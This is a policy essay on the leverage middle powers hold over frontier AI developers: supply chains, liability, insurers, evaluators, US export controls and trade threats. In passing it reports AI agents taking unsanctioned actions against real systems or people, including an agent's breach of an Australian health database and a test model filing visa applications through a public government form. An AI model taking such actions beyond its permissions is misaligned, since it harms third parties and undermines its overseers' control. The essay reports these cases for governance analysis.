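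Withholding Korean memory would take effect faster than withholding ASML's lithography machines. Assembly of new AI chips would slow within months without the memory, whereas chip factories could keep using the machines they have, at least until these needed parts or servicing. Under either measure, developers could continue training on chips already in American data centres.

The governments with this leverage have strong reasons not to use it. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and on chip exports for much of their growth. Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries in the semiconductor supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

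A state that hosts data centres could use ordinary domestic law to regulate training, by making planning permission or a grid connection conditional on reports of large training runs or on access for inspectors. A developer's easiest response would be to train in its home country and use the foreign site only to serve customers. The United States can also decide which chips a host state receives. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that future export controls could limit where it and its partners build.

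### Courts, insurers and public buyers

A developer can be held liable for harm in a country where its model was never on sale, because courts can often hear cases about damage on their territory. This might matter in cases like an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health database. To collect damages, a claimant needs a defendant with local assets or a court elsewhere that will enforce the judgment. Anthropic has subsidiaries and operations in Britain, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region.

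From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will cover software, including AI. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the maker was negligent. The rules do not cover a business's lost profits, and a case can take years. The rules are therefore better suited to deterring repeated, provable harms than to preventing a single disaster.

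Insurers can act before any harm occurs by refusing cover or making it conditional on audits. Much of the world's reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, comes from companies in Germany, Switzerland and London. Regulators there could ask these companies how much AI risk they carry. But a developer with over $100 billion in cash can pay all but the largest claims itself, so insurance may influence the businesses that use AI more than the companies that build it.

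Public contracts probably give these states the least leverage. The Pentagon, one of the richest customers in the world, wanted fewer restrictions on using Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two went to court. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* reported that the Pentagon was still using the models in June. If the Pentagon could not change a developer's terms this way, a health ministry in a medium-sized country is unlikely to do better alone.

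### Evaluators without powers

Expert evaluators give a state information, which is sometimes what it lacks most. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten rounds of testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An institute that finds such behaviour can publish its findings or warn other governments.

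Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. Almost every evaluation body they found had no power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions had legally required a developer to have its model evaluated.

The survey covered rules on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Prohibitions addressed how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do, so enforcement usually has to wait until someone has misused a system.

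The survey shows that most of these governments have not yet adopted legal powers that they could adopt alone, though it counts provisions and does not measure their strength or enforcement. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fill these gaps in domestic law before agreeing internationally on which capabilities to ban. If a coalition's members did so, their threats would also be more credible, because they could carry them out under existing law.

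### American trade threats

The United States can make it expensive for states to enforce rules against American companies. By February 2026 American officials had repeatedly threatened the EU over its rules for online platforms. *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that David Sacks, then a White House official, had called the rules "a digital speed trap" for American companies, and that President Macron of France predicted an American attack on the rules within months. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that planned new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

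The following month the EU fined Google €890 million for breaking competition rules in its app store and search engine. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day, promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties on American technology companies would be "entirely reversed" (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). The investigation uses Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs on a country if the government finds that its practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and that they harm American commerce.

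The EU sells the United States more than €500 billion of goods a year. An extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would raise over €5 billion a year, about six times the Google fine. European exporters would not pay all of it, but they would lose sales, and a government has to weigh those losses against a benefit from enforcement that it shares with the whole world. The second condition for a coalition is therefore that each member must gain more from enforcing a demand than it loses to retaliation.

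The threats did not stop the EU from fining Google. But that fine enforced an established law against a company with a large European business. Demanding that an American developer stop training a model would be legally newer and much more provocative. Leicht expects developers to ask the US government for help whenever a European rule seriously burdens them.

### The order of June 2026

The US government can also take the product away from everyone else. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against hacking. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around the safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with the White House about something else, then discussed it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to *The week that changed AI*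 (Nolan, 2026), Jassy had stressed that every leading developer's models worried him.

The next day the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under American export law, giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and contained no details of the security concern. The company had 90 minutes to comply, although agencies in the same department had approved Fable before its release, according to The Irish Times.

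The government lifted the controls on 30 June, Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the company had also agreed to work with the authorities on the security of future models and to report malicious use, and the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

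The order clearly caused Anthropic to change its conduct worldwide within hours. No foreign government has obtained anything comparable from a frontier developer. Yet even this order dealt with who could use Anthropic's models and did not stop the company from training new ones.

The order also shows how evaluators without legal powers can matter. A private company found a flaw, and two models were off the market within days because the finding reached officials who could act. A British or Singaporean institute that found a serious danger might achieve more by taking the evidence to the US government than by publishing it, though it could not control what the government did.

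### The allies ask for access

Leaders of the Group of Seven met at Evian, France, three days after the order. The order had cut off about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries that had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their products overnight, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had asked for an exemption for his country and that Washington refused.

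The delegations spoke mainly with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about making some countries or companies "trusted partners" with access to advanced American models (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*). They reached no agreement. In their joint statement, the leaders instead asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect finance, productivity and jobs (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

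The controls ended thirteen days after the summit, and allied complaints may have helped. But the stated reasons were all about Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation. American customers had also lost access, so the administration had domestic reasons to end the controls.

In August the administration agreed with the leading developers on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it did not plan to publish the framework or the list of trusted partners who would get early access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller American AI companies were also unhappy about the secrecy. A government that doesn't know the criteria for access cannot tell whether it would lose a place on the list by criticising an American developer. That uncertainty protects the companies even if Washington never removes anyone from the list.

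### The San Francisco Declaration

Several of the countries with the most leverage have since moved closer to the United States. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries take part in Pax Silica, an initiative the United States began in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

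The signatories declared that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavor". They defined sensitive technologies to include the materials and means of production for AI, and critical infrastructure to include ports, energy supplies and communications networks. They also supported coordinated efforts against economic coercion and supply-chain disruption. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which carries the full text, lists five proposed working groups, including ones on supply chains and AI adoption.

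The declaration creates no legal duty, so it does not forbid Japan or South Korea from withholding equipment or memory. But a country that did so to slow American developers would cause the kind of disruption it had just promised to help prevent. The declaration therefore makes the chokepoint politically harder to use, and it gives Washington a regular forum where it can notice early signs of dissent.

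It may also give the partners some influence. When announcing it, the State Department acknowledged that no country can secure AI's foundations alone. Five of the nine partners had also signed either the Finnish–Norwegian Call or the Paris Call. One proposed working group deals with the security and resilience of AI, and the definition of sensitive technologies mentions the risks of their misuse. A partner could raise the safety of frontier models there, though the companies' home state would be present.

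The US and China have been discussing AI dangers directly. In September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, talked about an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the channel was not operating by mid-November. If it starts, the two governments that host nearly all leading developers could manage some shared risks without consulting anyone else.

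### Chinese models as a substitute

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A user can then run the model on their own computers, where neither the developer nor a foreign government can switch it off.

These models give American developers some protection against a coalition's demands. If those demands delayed an American model or raised its price, some customers would switch to a Chinese model only months behind, and the developer could argue that it had lost business without anyone becoming safer. A coalition would also find it hard to enforce rules on a model that thousands of people had already copied.

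But a country that can fall back on a Chinese model loses less by banning an American one, so its threat to do so is more credible. Chinese developers might not keep releasing their best models, though. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to do that, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

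### What the home state obtained

The June order was only one of several things that the US government got from developers in 2026.

| Date | What the US government obtained or demanded | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline | Ended after 18 days |
| Late June | OpenAI faced a request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | OpenAI objected to making this permanent |
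| 4 August | Leading developers accepted government reviews of frontier models | Voluntary and unpublished |
| 29 September | Six companies promised audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| 9 October | The White House told AI companies to report and fix security incidents | No stated penalty |

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the September agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. They also promised to ensure that their models do not hack other systems. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord does not name a common auditor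 or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The accord is formally no stronger than the Paris Call. Both are promises, the second step of the scale. But Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord and not the Paris Call, and every signatory knew that Anthropic had lost its best products in an afternoon. Companies find it harder to refuse a voluntary request when the government making it has just used that kind of power against a developer.

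The October demand followed Anthropic's admission that a model it was testing had submitted twenty visa applications through a public State Department form. Anthropic told the department on a Thursday, and by Friday the White House was calling incident reports a national security obligation (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Singapore's incident-reporting pilot, proposed later that month, still had no agreed start date. If a developer's model attacked a hospital in Australia, the developer would now have clearer instructions to notify the US government than the Australian government.

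The United States' success shows that the companies can make such changes quickly, but they might not accept foreign demands on the same terms, because the United States mostly obtained things that served its own security. Both the accord and the Paris Call include outside evaluation, so the US government may object less to the safety measures than to foreign governments setting them.

### Should middle powers try to stop superintelligence?

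Leicht criticises a proposal by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for an agreement among middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, the penalties would escalate from sanctions to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population.

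Almost everyone in this debate agrees that middle powers together control things the United States needs, but they disagree about whether those governments would use this leverage, and for what.

The coalition would have to form and hold together. The EU and India alone would just about meet both thresholds, but India has signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Commission was expected to sign it. Leicht calls the plan all-in, with no way to back out and large rewards for any member that defects. Starmer's request in June for a separate British exemption supports him, since it showed a similar temptation on a small scale. Under the proposal, members would apply every penalty together, following rules fixed in advance, so that retaliation would be spread across all of them. This helps only if Washington cannot privately offer one member a better deal, and access to frontier models would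 be a very attractive offer.

The United States would also have to give way. Leicht sees no way that it would let other countries dictate its AI development, since control over it is a strategic necessity and an easy political win. European economic pressure probably helped make Trump retreat over Greenland, so American resolve has limits, but he gave up little by retreating. Giving up superintelligence while China continued would look to many Americans like losing the most important competition of the century. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which also calls for a halt, therefore builds its agreement around the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The middle-power plan needs to pressure both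 countries at once, and its members have less leverage over China, which already operates under export controls.

Both sides think the middle powers' position is weakening with time. The proposal's supporters want to act before either superpower believes that a decisive victory is close enough to justify any temporary loss. Leicht argues that foreign regulation of technology works best when politicians are not paying attention, and that this moment has passed. If AI becomes a source of overwhelming power, the supporters are probably right that economic threats will only get weaker, which is a reason to act early but doesn't show that acting early would succeed.

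Leicht's last objection is that the attempt does harm. He says that American advocates of AI safety already have to deny wanting to import European regulation, and that middle powers use their limited influence on a global mission instead of their own interests. The first claim is plausible but hard to measure. The administration rejects foreign rules, but it accepted outside audits and incident reports after a series of accidents, so foreign campaigns have not made those ideas unacceptable in Washington.

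Leicht wants middle powers to work on how they use AI, by strengthening their defences against misuse and protecting their economies. Schwab and colleagues' survey suggests that most already favour this approach, since their rules deal mainly with users and sellers. It would reduce many harms but leave decisions about training to others.

### Bargaining for access

A third group would use the same leverage to secure a supply of AI. A post from the research organisation Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China in return for guaranteed access to frontier models on equal terms. The middle powers would host data centres, adopt AI widely, invest in the developers and keep the option of supplying China instead. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos and should secure access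 to them through contracts, data-centre deals and credible trade threats.

Others would pool resources to reduce dependence. The mathematician Gitta Kutyniok wants Europe to invest jointly in models and chip design, following the example of the aircraft maker Airbus. Pax Silica also combines its members' industrial strengths, but under American leadership and around American developers.

Access deals are more realistic than a halt, because the companies want customers and the United States wants allies. But these deals conflict with safety demands. A country that has moved its hospitals and banks onto an American model would suffer badly if it banned that model, so the developer has less reason to believe a threat to do so. A government that has traded its data-centre sites for guaranteed access has also given up one of the few ways to influence training. It could ask for access and safety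 measures in the same negotiation, for instance by making incident reports and early testing part of the access contract. The Forethought post goes further and suggests demanding remote "kill switches" on American data centres, which the US government would be very unlikely to grant.

### When the companies want rules

A coalition's task is easier if the developer would like to be more careful but fears its rivals. The cost of complying, C, is then largely lost ground to competitors, and it falls if they have to comply too. Suppose a company's business is worth 100, the EU accounts for 12% of it, and the company sees an even chance of losing that share if it refuses a restriction. Its expected loss from refusing is 6. It would refuse if complying alone cost it 20, but would comply if the rule also bound every rival and the cost fell to 5.

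Some evidence suggests that developers see the problem this way. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" on AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the signatories included the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, the Google DeepMind scientist Ian Goodfellow and other senior employees of the leading developers, but none of the chief executives. Zvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, writes that AI companies went to the Evian summit with the message that frontier AI needs global rules.

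Such statements are easy to make, and a company may support a common rule because it doubts that governments will agree on one. Zvi also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Clubic reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured cooperation led by the United States at Evian, which does not amount to support for a coalition of other countries.

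A coalition can test how serious companies are about coordination by offering what they ask for, the same specific rule for every developer that sells in its markets. A company that had called for coordination would find it awkward to lobby against such a rule in Washington. Employees who signed the red lines statement could help define the rule and recognise when their employer broke it. The rule would have to cover Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, because the others are unwilling to stop if a competitor would gain an advantage by continuing.
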